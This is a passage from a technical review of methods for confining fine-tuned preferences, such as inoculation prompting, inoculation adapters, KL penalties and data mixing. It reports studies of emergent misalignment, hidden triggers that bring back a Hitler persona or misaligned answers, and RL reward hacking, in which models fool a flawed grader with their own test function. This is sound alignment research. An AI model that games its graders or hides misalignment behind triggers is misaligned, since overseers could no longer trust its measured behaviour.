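The researchers compared three versions of the adapter with four other methods: inoculation prompting, preventative steering, CAFT and a KL penalty. The plain version strongly suppressed unwanted traits but also weakened wanted ones, probably because the task adapter had learned to work with an adapter that was then removed. The other two versions add gates to weaken the wanted traits less.

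A gate is a set of numbers between 0 and 1, computed from the layer's input, that turns each of the frozen adapter's r components up or down:

frozen adapter's contribution = B₀(g × A₀x)

Here g is the list of gate values, each multiplying the matching entry of A₀x. Every gate starts at 0.5 and learns 30 times as fast as the task adapter. In the *complementary* version, the task adapter's components are also multiplied by 1 − g, so its contribution shrinks as the gated adapter's grows.

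| Version | Suppression of unwanted traits | Retention of wanted traits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Strong | Lower than with inoculation prompting or preventative steering |
| Gated | Stronger than with preventative steering | About the same as with preventative steering |
| Complementary gates | About the same as with preventative steering | About the same as with plain fine-tuning |

These are averages over the nine setups, and the ranking varied greatly between them. CAFT and the KL penalty did worse on average. The confidence intervals are too wide to tell how much better the adapters are than inoculation prompting or preventative steering.

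Three of the nine setups in the comparison were chosen because instructions could not reliably produce the unwanted trait, which lowers the average for inoculation prompting. On the other hand, the researchers used the best of three versions of inoculation prompting and preventative steering in each emergent-misalignment setup, and the best of three KL weights in every setup, but they used the first inoculation adapter they trained.

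The poor result for the KL penalty in *Inoculation Adapters* seems to contradict Soligo and colleagues' success in confining bad medical advice. Different goals probably explain the different results. *Inoculation Adapters* tests whether a wanted trait, such as French, spreads to new prompts, and a KL penalty on general prompts works against that spread. The coding assistant's developer doesn't want the preference to spread outside its scope, so this result is a poor reason to reject a KL penalty.

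#### Does the content of the adapter matter?

The irrelevant sentence about Venus showed that part of inoculation prompting's effect can come from conditionalisation. In a similar control, the researchers replaced the inoculation adapter with either an adapter carrying an unrelated trait or a random adapter of the same size. The random adapter made almost no difference. The unrelated-trait adapter suppressed the unwanted trait in several setups, but much less than the inoculation adapter did, and it also weakened the wanted trait. Some of the effect therefore still comes from conditionalisation, but most of the suppression depends on what the adapter has learned.

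Adapters trained on general conversations suppressed unwanted traits about as well as adapters trained on the task's own prompts, so the adapter's training examples didn't need to share a subject with the task data.

The gates have another drawback. In three setups, traits suppressed by inoculation prompting came back when prompts merely resembled the inoculation instruction or the task's subject. This did not happen with the plain adapter, but it did to some extent with the complementary gates.

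### An adapter for the coding assistant

The coding assistant's inoculation adapter should learn only the excess, which is using the standard library even when a package is clearly better. Its training set would consist mainly of requests where this is the case, answered with standard-library code such as a home-made cipher or a slow Python loop over 40 million readings. The developer should also include requests where the two options are about equally good, answered as the starting model would answer them, so that the adapter does not learn the wanted preference as well.

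Those ties matter in the log-odds model because, as with inoculation prompting, an answer's initial push on the preference *a* is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. The table compares the push from a good training answer, where the options are equal, with that from a home-made cipher, where the package is 4 units better. Both adapters are invented examples.

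| Frozen adapter | Push from a good answer | Push from a home-made cipher |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| Favours the standard library everywhere (a = 4, b = 1) | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Favours it only where it is worse (a = 0, b = −0.5) | 0.50 | 0.12 |

Without an adapter, one flawed answer pushes the preference about twice as hard as a good one. The general adapter removes almost all of the push from good answers, so the assistant would learn little of the wanted preference. The narrow adapter leaves the push from good answers intact and cuts the push from flawed answers to an eighth.

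By the same calculation, if the preference data contain no home-made ciphers or other flawed answers, the narrow adapter has nothing to absorb, and the good answers can still raise *a* everywhere. Like inoculation prompting, the method therefore suits data with faults that are hard to find and remove. If the data are clean but cover only everyday requests, the developer still needs counterexamples or a penalty on prompts outside the scope.

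The developer can first check the adapter on the starting model, as with an inoculation instruction. The clear-loss rate should be high and the rate at ties should be near 50%. If the rate at ties is much higher, the adapter needs more ties in its training data.

The method should work better on a side effect that is clearly distinct from the preference. For example, if standard-library answers tend to be long, the developer could train an inoculation adapter on needlessly long answers about cooking and travel. The closest evidence that this could work comes from the setups with poetic style and capital letters.

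## Checking whether spill-over returns when prompts resemble the training data

Suppose that after training with one of these techniques, the coding assistant recommends a package for nearly every encryption request in the clear-loss set. That result covers only requests worded like those in the set. Most requests in the preference data may have begun with "Our nightly script", and every answer may have been a single function with a docstring (a short description at the top of the code). When a customer asks for encryption in that style, the assistant might still write its own cipher.

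Most research on this problem concerns bad behaviour, specifically conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples makes misaligned answers more likely under every prompt, and even more likely when a prompt shares a topic, format or phrasing with the training data. Common mitigations may remove most of the general increase but leave much of the additional increase for similar prompts, which standard tests don't measure.

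### Diluting bad examples with good ones

Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code from the original work on emergent misalignment with ordinary, helpful chat answers. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures with different shares of insecure code, then asked the models the eight standard questions, none of which is about code. They asked the questions both without a system prompt and with one telling the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string.

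| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard questions | GPT-4o, answer as a Python string | GPT-4.1, standard questions | GPT-4.1, answer as a Python string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The figures are rates of misaligned answers, averaged over at least three training runs. GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions once a tenth of its training data was good. Under the Python-string prompt, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% barely lowered GPT-4o's rate and lowered GPT-4.1's by just over a quarter. Some misalignment remained even when insecure code made up only 5% of the mix.

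Misaligned answers also came back when the question was put inside a web-application template and, less strongly, when a note said that the user was a professional Python programmer. In DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model trained on a mix containing bad security advice, the cue was a request to explain the answer to a complete beginner. Ordinary users often write such things. A coding assistant mostly receives code-like prompts, so testing it only on general chat questions would leave out most of its real use.

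The rate of misaligned answers also varied widely between questions, which the averages did not show. When the researchers offered GPT-4o one wish under the Python-string prompt, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code in the training data and fell at higher shares. To check this, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

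### Training on good examples afterwards

A developer who finds a problem late may try to correct it with more training. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training models on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 helpful chat answers. After training on 10,000, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%, with the Python-string prompt.

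That ratio overstates the remaining problem. With 100 answers to each of eight questions from three models, 0.41% is about ten answers out of 2,400. It is also far below the 22% or more that remained after mixing, although the two experiments used different amounts of good data and so don't show which order is better. The more useful finding is that the remaining misalignment was concentrated. In one GPT-4o model that looked clean on the standard questions, it appeared on only two of the eight. The same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and with a second source of good answers.

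Larger gaps can persist in commercial training. Dubiński and colleagues point out that in Anthropic's work on reward hacking, training on human feedback fixed the model's behaviour only in chat. Up to 70% of the misalignment remained on some tests in which the model acts through tools.

### Inoculation instructions as triggers

The instruction that inoculation prompting adds is itself a cue. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The models behaved well without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts, including one telling them to be "maximally truth-seeking". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code did this.

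Even an instruction that means the opposite of the training instruction can act as a trigger. The researchers inoculated models against the Hitler persona with "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This worked in nine of ten training runs, but restoring the instruction made those nine models identify as Hitler almost every time. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some models but made others identify as Hitler up to 90% of the time.

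Some of this would have happened without inoculation. Models trained on the same data with no instruction identified as Hitler 31% of the time, and 69% of the time when told to be funny. The effect of inoculation is clearer with the inoculation instruction itself, which produced no Hitler answers in those models and nearly 100% in the inoculated ones. The instruction's wording also matters. When the instruction was instead to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might, only close paraphrases of it brought the persona back.

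Spill-over can also return when the user's own message explains the bad behaviour in training, as in the control experiment where users asked for insecure code for teaching. When Dubiński and colleagues put the standard questions inside a similar classroom request, GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with only 0.3% for GPT-4o.

The method works better when the training answers come from the model itself. The researchers told GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B to answer trivia questions wrongly, then trained separate copies of GPT-4.1 on each set of answers, keeping the instruction in place. They discarded every answer containing a word that began with "a" so that the model still had something to learn. Under the original instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and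 21.6% after training on Qwen's. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer triggered misaligned answers in the copy trained on its own answers. Training on their own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but not Qwen3-32B.

Including reasoning in the training answers also helped. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the instruction was 18.4% after ordinary training on Qwen's wrong answers and 3.1% when those answers included the reasoning that led to them. Much of that drop may have had another cause, because the rate was 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning and left only its empty tags.

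O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, invented a token as a cue, since one with no prior meaning might avoid accidental triggers. They trained a model with 120 billion weights on documents explaining that unsafe behaviour belonged only where the token appeared, then trained it on risky advice with the token in the system prompt. Without the token, the model gave risky advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model not trained on the documents. But prompts that resembled the training prompts still increased misalignment when the token was absent. Ordinary inoculation prompting worked at least as well, and the benefits did not carry over reliably to a smaller and a larger model.

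### Stratified inoculation prompting

Ordinary inoculation puts the instruction on every training example, so the model never sees how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* proposes stratified inoculation prompting to fill this gap. The developer sets aside a small pool of clean examples, which show the wanted trait without the unwanted one, and gives the instruction only to the rest. The clean examples get many other prompts:

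- neutral ones, such as "You are a helpful assistant"
- irrelevant facts
- requests for the opposite of the unwanted trait
- an explicit order not to follow the inoculation instruction

The researchers tested this in six setups of about 5,000 examples each, using five models. Only 5% of the examples, or about 250, were clean, but each appeared about five times, so they filled a quarter of the training positions. The table shows, on a scale of 0 to 100, how strongly the trained models displayed the unwanted trait under six kinds of prompt that did not ask for it. All-clean training used a clean version of every example.

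| Unwanted trait | Ordinary inoculation | Stratified inoculation | All-clean training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | 31.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 |
| Poetic style | 21.0 | 14.1 | 17.1 |
| Sycophancy | 50.7 | 25.3 | 21.2 |
| Dangerous sports advice | 62.5 | 31.6 | 30.1 |
| Harmful financial advice | 79.1 | 28.6 | 3.9 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 72.9 | 29.7 | 19.7 |

Stratified inoculation did better than ordinary inoculation in every row, including the two harmless styles at the top. It also kept an average of 97% of the wanted trait relative to all-clean training. However, under a plain prompt, the starting model already scored 28 for sycophancy but only 8 for harmful financial advice, so a similar final score means a much larger remaining problem in the financial setup. In all three setups with harmful advice, the strongest cues were prompts structured like the inoculation instruction, such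 as "You give thorough financial advice."

Part of the gain came from repeating the clean examples, and part came from removing the inoculation instruction from their prompts. Repeating the examples just as often but keeping the instruction improved the results less.

A simpler method is to train on the 250 clean examples alone, repeating each about 20 times. For capitals and poetic style, this kept about as much of the wanted trait as stratified inoculation and left slightly less of the unwanted one. It failed badly in the financial setup, where nearly half of the answers were too corrupted to score. A developer with a few hundred well-checked examples of an ordinary preference should therefore try training on those alone before trying a more complex method.

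Three further results help a developer prepare the clean pool. When 5% of the supposedly clean examples contained the unwanted trait, the average score rose from 22 to 30, and when half did, it rose to 59. Adding the instruction to clean examples by mistake did almost no harm, so any doubtful example should get the instruction. The clean examples also have to show the wanted trait. When they were neutral English answers instead of French ones, the model hardly used French under an ordinary prompt, although all the remaining training answers were in French. For the coding assistant, the clean pool would therefore need plenty of good standard-library answers as well as encryption requests answered with a package.

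The researchers built matching clean and flawed versions of every answer, so they always knew which was which. Real data would contain subtler faults, and a filter might keep missing the same kind of fault. The researchers also did not search systematically for prompts that bring the unwanted trait back.

### Sealing the instruction

A model can also be repaired after inoculation. In a 2026 post, Gautam and Shah describe "sealing" the inoculation prompt with consistency training, which teaches a model to give the same answer whether or not some extra text is present. They first trained three open models on harmful advice with an inoculation prompt, then sampled about 200 answers from each model without the prompt, when it behaved well. Finally, they put the prompt back in front of the same questions and trained each model for one pass to give those good answers.

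Before sealing, the three models trained on dangerous sports advice were misaligned 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the prompt was restored. After sealing, the rate was near zero in all three. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead of the sealing examples only partly reduced the misalignment, so the content of those examples mattered.

Gautam and Shah then tried 17 other prompts, including paraphrases and personas such as a sports professional talking to a friend. Averaged over the three models, no paraphrase or persona produced more than 4% misaligned answers for any dataset. The exceptions were prompts that openly asked for malice, which still elicited some misaligned answers from the models trained on medical and financial advice.

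These results are strong for a step that takes so little effort, but the probes were all instructions, and none imitated the format of the training requests, as the Python-string prompt does. The training data also contained no wanted trait, so the experiment can't show whether sealing preserves one. The developer of the coding assistant could take good answers to plainly worded encryption requests and train the assistant to give the same answers when cues from the preference data are added to the requests. The developer should also include some in-scope requests with standard-library answers, so that the assistant doesn't learn to choose packages whenever a cue appears.

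### A checking procedure

Nobody has published a test of this kind for an ordinary preference, but the experiments on bad behaviour suggest how to build one:

1. List the surface features of the preference data, including any instruction that a mitigation added.
2. Add each feature to out-of-scope questions, one at a time and then all together.
3. Ask the starting model the same questions.
4. Report the results for each question as well as the averages.
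5. Repeat the check after any later training.

**Listing the features.** The developer compares the preference data with everything else in the training mix and looks for whatever is common in one and rare in the other. Simple counts of opening words, formats, lengths and system prompts will find most of it. For the coding assistant, the list and the matching test prompts might look like this:

| Feature of the preference data | Encryption request with that feature |
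|---|---|
| Requests begin with "Our nightly script" | "Our nightly script saves customer records. Encrypt them." |
| Answers are one function with a docstring | "Encrypt these records. Reply with one function and a docstring." |
| Requests concern files and dates | "Encrypt a CSV file of invoices, named by date." |
| The system prompt is "You help data teams with Python" | The plain request under that system prompt |
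| The inoculation instruction says "Use the standard library even where a package is clearly better" | The plain request under "Use a package where it is clearly better" |

The last row uses an instruction that is similar in form to the original but harmless in meaning, because such instructions acted as triggers in Dubiński and colleagues' work. The developer should also test the original instruction, but a bad recommendation in that test is less worrying because the prompt asks for it.

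Some triggers are hard to guess from the wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports a way to find them using a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it starts to answer. In two sizes of Qwen2.5, the researchers compared the activations under many system prompts with the average over the inoculated training examples. Prompts with closer activations tended to bring back more of the suppressed behaviour, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.77 for emergent misalignment and 0.90 and 0.92 for writing in capitals, a harmless style. For capitals, similarity between the texts of the prompts did not predict the behaviour. The researchers chose which layer to read by its correlation with the behaviour, which gave this method an advantage over the text comparison. The method is still useful for ranking a few hundred real customer prompts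 and testing the closest ones first.

**Crossing the features with questions.** Deliberately adding cues to test prompts greatly reduces the number of prompts needed. Suppose the clear-loss rate is 1.8% without a certain cue and 11.9% with it. If one test prompt in ten happens to contain the cue, the overall rate is 2.8%, and the developer would need about 3,500 prompts to detect the difference from 1.8%, by the sample-size formula given earlier. If every prompt contains the cue, about 95 are enough.

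A feature added to a request must not change the right answer. For example, "We can't install anything on this server" does not belong on the list because it is a good reason to avoid packages. The engineers who judged the plain requests should check each new version.

A request for a single function might make any model slightly less likely to suggest a package, so the developer compares the trained model with the starting model. For requests with the feature, the developer measures how much more often the trained model suggests a package than the starting model does. The developer then subtracts the same difference for plain requests. The table shows invented results for 40 clear-loss requests.

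| Feature added | Starting model | Trained model | Extra rise due to the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8% | 2.0% | |
| "Our nightly script" | 2.0% | 2.3% | 0.1 points |
| One function with a docstring | 2.7% | 11.9% | 9.0 points |
| Training system prompt | 1.8% | 2.5% | 0.5 points |

Here the mitigation seems to have worked when tested on plain requests, but the docstring format brings the preference back where it does harm. Testing six features on three measures gives 18 chances of a false alarm, so the developer should confirm any apparent trigger on new requests before acting on it.

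Reporting the failure rate for each request, as well as the average, shows whether failures are concentrated in a few requests. An average of 11.9% could mean that the assistant fails about one time in eight on every request, or that it fails every time on four of the 40 requests and about 2% of the time on the rest. If the failures are concentrated, the developer should look for what the four requests have in common, perhaps that they all involve storing passwords, and write counterexamples about it. If the failures are spread evenly, it would be better to vary the format of the training answers, so that docstrings appear just as often in answers that use packages.

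The check should be repeated after later training, using prompts that contain cues from the training data as well as plain ones. Later training can undo a mitigation, as it did for Soligo and colleagues, or hide the preference only on plain prompts. A change to the product may also matter, even if the model stays the same. For example, if a new code editor adds a template to every request and the template asks for a docstring, a cue that used to be rare will appear in every prompt. Test prompts should also vary in length, because length alone can change the measured spill-over rate.

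### When dependence on context is the goal

A context-sensitive preference is supposed to appear in some contexts and not in others, so a difference between prompts is not a fault in itself. What matters is whether the feature that triggers the preference is also the one that justifies it. The log-odds model can separate the two:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + cx + dz + bq

Here x is 1 when the request has a feature that justifies the preference, such as a server where nobody can install packages, and z is 1 when it has an incidental feature, such as asking for a docstring. Each is 0 otherwise. The developer wants c to be positive and d to be zero. In the invented results above, asking for a docstring raises the trained model's log-odds by about 1.9 and the starting model's by about 0.4, so training has added about 1.5 to d. If b is 1, that increase affects the log-odds as much as 1.5 units of quality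 would.

To classify a feature, the developer can ask whether a careful engineer who learned of it would change the recommendation. Some features, such as script length, are hard to classify. Short scripts can often avoid dependencies, but only because they usually do simple work, and a short script that encrypts records still needs a package. The developer can test whether the assistant relies on length by changing the task while keeping the script short, then changing the length while keeping the task the same. If the recommendation changes with the length, the assistant has learned to use length as a stand-in for how simple the task is.

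A user's choice can also justify a trigger. ChatGPT users who picked the Nerdy personality had asked for playful answers, so playfulness under that prompt was within scope. A coding customer who turns on "Prefer Python's standard library" has made a similar choice. *Don't Inoculate Everything* restricts the trigger further, with a version of stratified inoculation that ties the unwanted trait to a secret password. The trait was much weaker when the password was wrong or missing. A company could reserve the password for its own researchers by removing it from customers' messages before they reach the model.

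Even a justified trigger needs testing, because it can switch on more than the developer intended. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, cues from insecure code brought out harmful advice and extreme views on subjects unrelated to code. Ordinary preferences may be less prone to this, but the developer should still run the in-scope, spill-over and clear-loss tests with the standard-library switch both on and off. Engineers should also judge the clear-loss requests again, given the customer's choice.

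## Choosing and combining the techniques

A developer who has written down the scope and built the tests still has to decide which technique to try first. Two studies compared several techniques on the same training data. One ranked the KL penalty above data mixing, and the other ranked data mixing higher. Both mostly studied bad behaviour, so their rankings can help a developer choose a starting point for an ordinary preference but can't replace testing with that preference.

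### Seven methods and a few good examples

Azarbal and colleagues assumed that a developer has only a small set of good examples, which doesn't cover every situation where a behaviour might spread. In their first experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice and tried to keep it well behaved on other subjects. They had about 300 examples of good answers and compared seven methods:

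- data mixing, in some runs with extra weight on the good answers
- a KL penalty on the good examples
- a representation constraint, which kept the model's internal activations on those examples close to the starting model's
- gradient projection, which removed the part of each training step that would have changed the loss on the good examples
- DPO on pairs of good and bad answers, alongside the medical data
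- Safe LoRA
- O-LoRA

Gradient projection follows from the earlier calculation about counterexamples. If g is the gradient of the loss on the medical data and h is the gradient on the good examples, the method replaces g with

g − (g·h / h·h) h

The result is at right angles to h, so a small training step leaves the loss on the good examples almost unchanged.

Plain mixing did not help, and it made answers to general questions slightly worse. Giving the good answers extra weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical behaviour. The KL penalty and DPO gave the best trade-offs. Safe LoRA did worse than the other plotted methods, and O-LoRA did so badly that the researchers left it off their plots. Repeated runs of each method gave similar results.

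The second experiment used the divisor problems that had taught a small Gemma model to agree with wrong answers. The only good examples were corrections of mistakes about capital cities. Gradient projection gave the best combination of skill and honesty, and the KL penalty and the representation constraint also looked promising. The error bars were wide even with six training runs, so this ranking is weak evidence. Safe LoRA again did poorly. Azarbal and colleagues suspect that the difference between a chat model and its base version captures refusal of harmful requests but not resistance to flattery, which chat training may have weakened.

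The KL penalty beat mixing by a wide margin, even though both used the same examples. One of the researchers explained that the good answers had not come from the model itself, so mixing taught the model to imitate the patterns of that particular dataset, while the penalty kept it close to its own earlier behaviour. The researcher also acknowledged that the answers came from a set of comparisons, and that some of the preferred ones were good only relative to the rejected alternative. In a further test, mixing in a more varied safety dataset worked better.

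### Five defences and four harmful datasets

Kaczér and colleagues first posted their study in 2025 with four methods: a KL penalty, LDIFS (a penalty on changes in internal activations), preventative steering and data mixing. The latest version, published at ICML in 2026, adds inoculation prompting. The researchers trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 5,400 subtly harmful answers about code, law, medicine or security. The table shows their results averaged over the four subjects.

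| Method | 7B model: misaligned answers to general questions | 7B model: harmful answers on the training subject | 32B model: misaligned answers to general questions | 32B model: harmful answers on the training subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| LDIFS | 18.8% | 36.0% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
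| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| Mixing in 5% random examples | 2.2% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 41.2% |
| Mixing in 5% selected examples | 1.0% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

The last row uses the loss-based selection described earlier.

Preventative steering left the least misalignment but also removed much of the narrow behaviour, especially in the larger model. Both kinds of mixing kept nearly all of the narrow behaviour. For a developer who wants to keep an instilled preference, this difference matters more than removing the last percentage point of spill-over. The KL penalty produced the most coherent models. With it, only 1.3% of the smaller model's answers to general questions were incoherent, compared with 18.1% without mitigation and 13.4% with selected mixing.

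On harmless tasks, only the KL penalty kept the model from learning arithmetic with swapped symbols. Preventative steering raised accuracy on the Faroese questions from 41.6% to 48.8%, though the researchers could not establish why. But in RL on school maths problems, the same steering strength left accuracy at 38.3%, far below the 66.3% the model had scored before training. RL reached 91.0% with inoculation prompting and 91.3% with mixing, about the same as ordinary RL.

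Kaczér and colleagues conclude that mixing in selected examples is the best method overall, but nearly all the figures for the harmful datasets come from single training runs, so small differences mean little. The test may also underestimate inoculation prompting, because it used the same instruction, to be an evil, malicious assistant, for all four subjects. That instruction does not describe subtly bad legal advice well, and in earlier experiments inoculation worked better when the instruction described the fault accurately.

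### Why the rankings differ

The two studies tested different KL penalties. Azarbal and colleagues applied theirs to a separate set of good examples, while Kaczér and colleagues applied theirs to the harmful training data, where it directly opposed the narrow behaviour they were trying to keep. This difference is probably the main reason the penalty looked better in the first study.

The amount of mixed-in data can't explain much, since 5% of 5,400 is 270 examples, close to the 300 that Azarbal and colleagues had. The quality of the data is a more likely cause. Kaczér and colleagues also tried mixing in the model's own answers, which partially tests the explanation Azarbal's group gave. At the same 5% share, misalignment in the smaller model averaged 2.4% with the model's own answers and 2.2% with the public ones. In the larger model, the averages were 5.1% and 5.2%. Using answers from another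 source therefore did not make mixing less effective here, which suggests that the flaws in the earlier study's answers did more damage than their source.

The scoring also differed between the two studies. On a scale from 0 to 100, Azarbal and colleagues counted any answer below 80 as misaligned, while Kaczér and colleagues counted only coherent answers below 30. A mixture that removed the worst answers but left many mediocre ones would look much better on the second measure.

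An experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes closer to a fair comparison. They trained the goblin habit under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and tried to keep it from spreading to other system prompts. In one version, they applied a KL penalty to answers given without a system prompt. In the other, they sampled the starting model's answers without a system prompt and mixed them into the training data.

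| Model and method | Goblins under the training prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no mitigation | 56.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, KL penalty | 61.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, mixing | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no mitigation | 60.1% | 50.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KL penalty | 64.0% | 6.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mixing | 64.7% | 5.4% |

The two methods performed almost equally well, as the equation for the mixing loss predicts when the answers come from the starting model. This result is some of the best evidence that an ordinary habit can be confined to the training prompt, because neither method reduced the habit under that prompt. Reward hacking was confined less completely. In Llama, it fell from 87.1% to about 25% under other prompts.

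In the goblin experiment, the model only had to distinguish one system prompt from another. The coding assistant has to distinguish an encryption request from a date-parsing request under the same system prompt, which is harder, and nobody has run the comparison for that case.

### Confinement or weaker learning

A model may show a trained behaviour less often on other subjects only because it has learned the behaviour less well. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, provide a way to check for this. They trained five models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject, varying the learning rate, training time, LoRA rank and other settings. They compared how often each model showed the behaviour on that subject and on others.

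For each pair of subjects, the results fell close to a straight line:

z(other subject) = α + β × z(training subject)

Here z is a rate converted to a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 16% becomes about −1 and 2.3% becomes about −2. The slope β measures how quickly the behaviour spreads as the model learns it. The models mostly followed the same line. When the researchers predicted each model's results from the other four, the line typically explained 94% of the variation for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice.

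Changing the LoRA rank or the weight decay (a pull on the weights towards zero) mostly moved a model along the line relating spill-over to learning. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slopes for unsafe advice varied by no more than 0.13. A lower rank therefore reduced spill-over mainly by reducing learning, and a developer could get much the same result by stopping training earlier.

Restricting training to the last three layers did lower the slope for unsafe advice in the same model, by a median of 0.28 compared with training all layers. But the choice of layers made almost no difference to sycophancy, which appeared about as often on other subjects as on the training subject. An ordinary preference could behave either way, and the coding assistant's developer can find out which with one extra run that trains only the last few layers.

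The line also helps in judging the KL penalty of Kaczér and colleagues. In the smaller model, a penalty weight of 0.1 reduced bad medical advice from 51.7% to 35.8%, a fall of 0.41 in z. If the slope were 1, weaker learning alone would have reduced misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to about 10%. The actual rate was 1.6%, so the penalty seems to have confined the behaviour as well as weakened it. The slope of 1 is an assumption, since Mukherjee and colleagues did not test these general questions.

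A developer can draw a similar line by plotting the clear-loss rate against the in-scope rate for copies of the model saved during plain preference training. In the log-odds model, a uniform shift gives a straight line with slope 1 if both axes use log-odds. A mitigation is worth using only if it gives a lower clear-loss rate than the line shows at the same in-scope rate.

### Combining techniques

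The goblin experiment already combined two techniques, a training prompt that tied the habit to one context and a penalty that protected the others. Zhao and colleagues call this combination persona-preserving regularisation. They also tried it on a bad behaviour in RL, using programming problems with a flawed grader that a model could fool by writing its own test function. All training used a prompt that described the model as a programmer, except for inoculation, which used a prompt encouraging hacks instead.

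| Training of Qwen3-4B | Correct solutions, programmer prompt | Reward hacking, programmer prompt | Reward hacking, prompt that forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary RL | 45.4% | 49.8% | 53.6% |
| RL with a KL penalty under the training prompt | 40.7% | 0% | 0% |
| RL with inoculation prompting | 39.1% | 42.7% | 39.1% |
| RL with a KL penalty under the default prompt | 44.2% | 0.2% | 0% |

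Applying the penalty under the default prompt stopped the hacking and seems to have kept most of the improvement in correct solutions. Accuracy varied by several points between runs, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

Hacking also disappeared under the training prompt, where the penalty did not apply. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to discover the hack, so RL had fewer chances to reward it. The same effect could prevent a model from learning a desired preference that it rarely shows at first. The coding assistant should be less vulnerable to this, since its starting model already chooses the standard library in about half of the in-scope cases.

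*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests whether inoculation prompting and alignment pretraining interfere with each other. Alignment pretraining selects the text for a model's initial training so that the model starts out with better tendencies. The researchers used inoculation prompting on two models with such pretraining and one without, each with 6.9 billion weights. A strong inoculation instruction reduced emergent misalignment from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3% in all three models. At each of three instruction strengths, the effect with alignment pretraining was within 3 percentage points of the effect without it.

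This is good evidence against serious interference but weak evidence that the combination is better than inoculation alone. The three models had nearly the same misalignment rate before inoculation, so alignment pretraining had added little protection. A margin of 3 points is also large compared with a rate of 7%. In the same study, instructions that asked for the bad trait worked better than irrelevant ones, which suggests that conditionalisation was not the only cause.

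Inoculation also combines well with the later sealing step. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) report in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* that sealing worked about equally well when they discarded the poorly scored answers, leaving about 126 of the 200. But sealing copies whatever the model does under a plain prompt, so if the coding assistant still writes its own ciphers there, sealing will reinforce the mistake.

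O'Brien and colleagues got a less encouraging result when they combined explanatory documents with an invented token. When the prompt mentioned a quarantine, their model's rate of risky advice rose from 21% to 51%, about the same as without the documents.

Combining techniques can also reduce retention. If two mitigations each retain 80% of the wanted change and act independently, together they retain only 64%. Two techniques interact if their combined effect, in log-odds, differs from the sum of their separate effects. To measure this, the developer needs four models: one with neither technique, one with each alone, and one with both. Detecting an interaction takes about twice as many prompts per model as detecting a simple difference of the same size, because four measured rates contribute noise instead of two.

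### The techniques compared

| Technique | What it requires | What it confines | Best evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | Correct answers to cases where the favoured option loses | The choice between options, on similar requests | Ordinary safety behaviour: with 248 look-alikes, Xue and colleagues' model refused 59.2% of harmless but suspicious prompts, against 99.9% with general examples | They give little protection to requests that differ from them |
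| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that makes the starting model show the excess | The trait that the instruction names | Harmless traits: Tan and colleagues' models learned Spanish without the capitals that always came with it | Prompts similar to the instruction can bring the trait back, as *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports |
| KL penalty | The starting model's output probabilities and a set of out-of-scope prompts | Changes on prompts like the guard prompts | Harmless habit: goblins under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% for Zhao and colleagues | Soligo and colleagues' model became broadly misaligned again when training continued without the penalty |
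| Data mixing | Good answers to out-of-scope prompts | Changes on prompts like the mixed-in ones | Harmless habit: the same rate fell from 39.4% to 4.0% | It can hide bad behaviour that returns on prompts resembling the training data, as Dubiński and colleagues found |
| LoRA | Trainable adapters | The preference, but only to projects where the developer attaches the adapter | Bad behaviour: rank barely changed the slope for Mukherjee and colleagues | A single added direction can affect many subjects |
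| Inoculation adapter | Examples that show only the excess | The trait that the adapter has learned | Mixed traits: the version with complementary gates kept wanted traits about as well as plain training in *Inoculation Adapters* | The plain version also weakens wanted traits |

### Four questions for choosing

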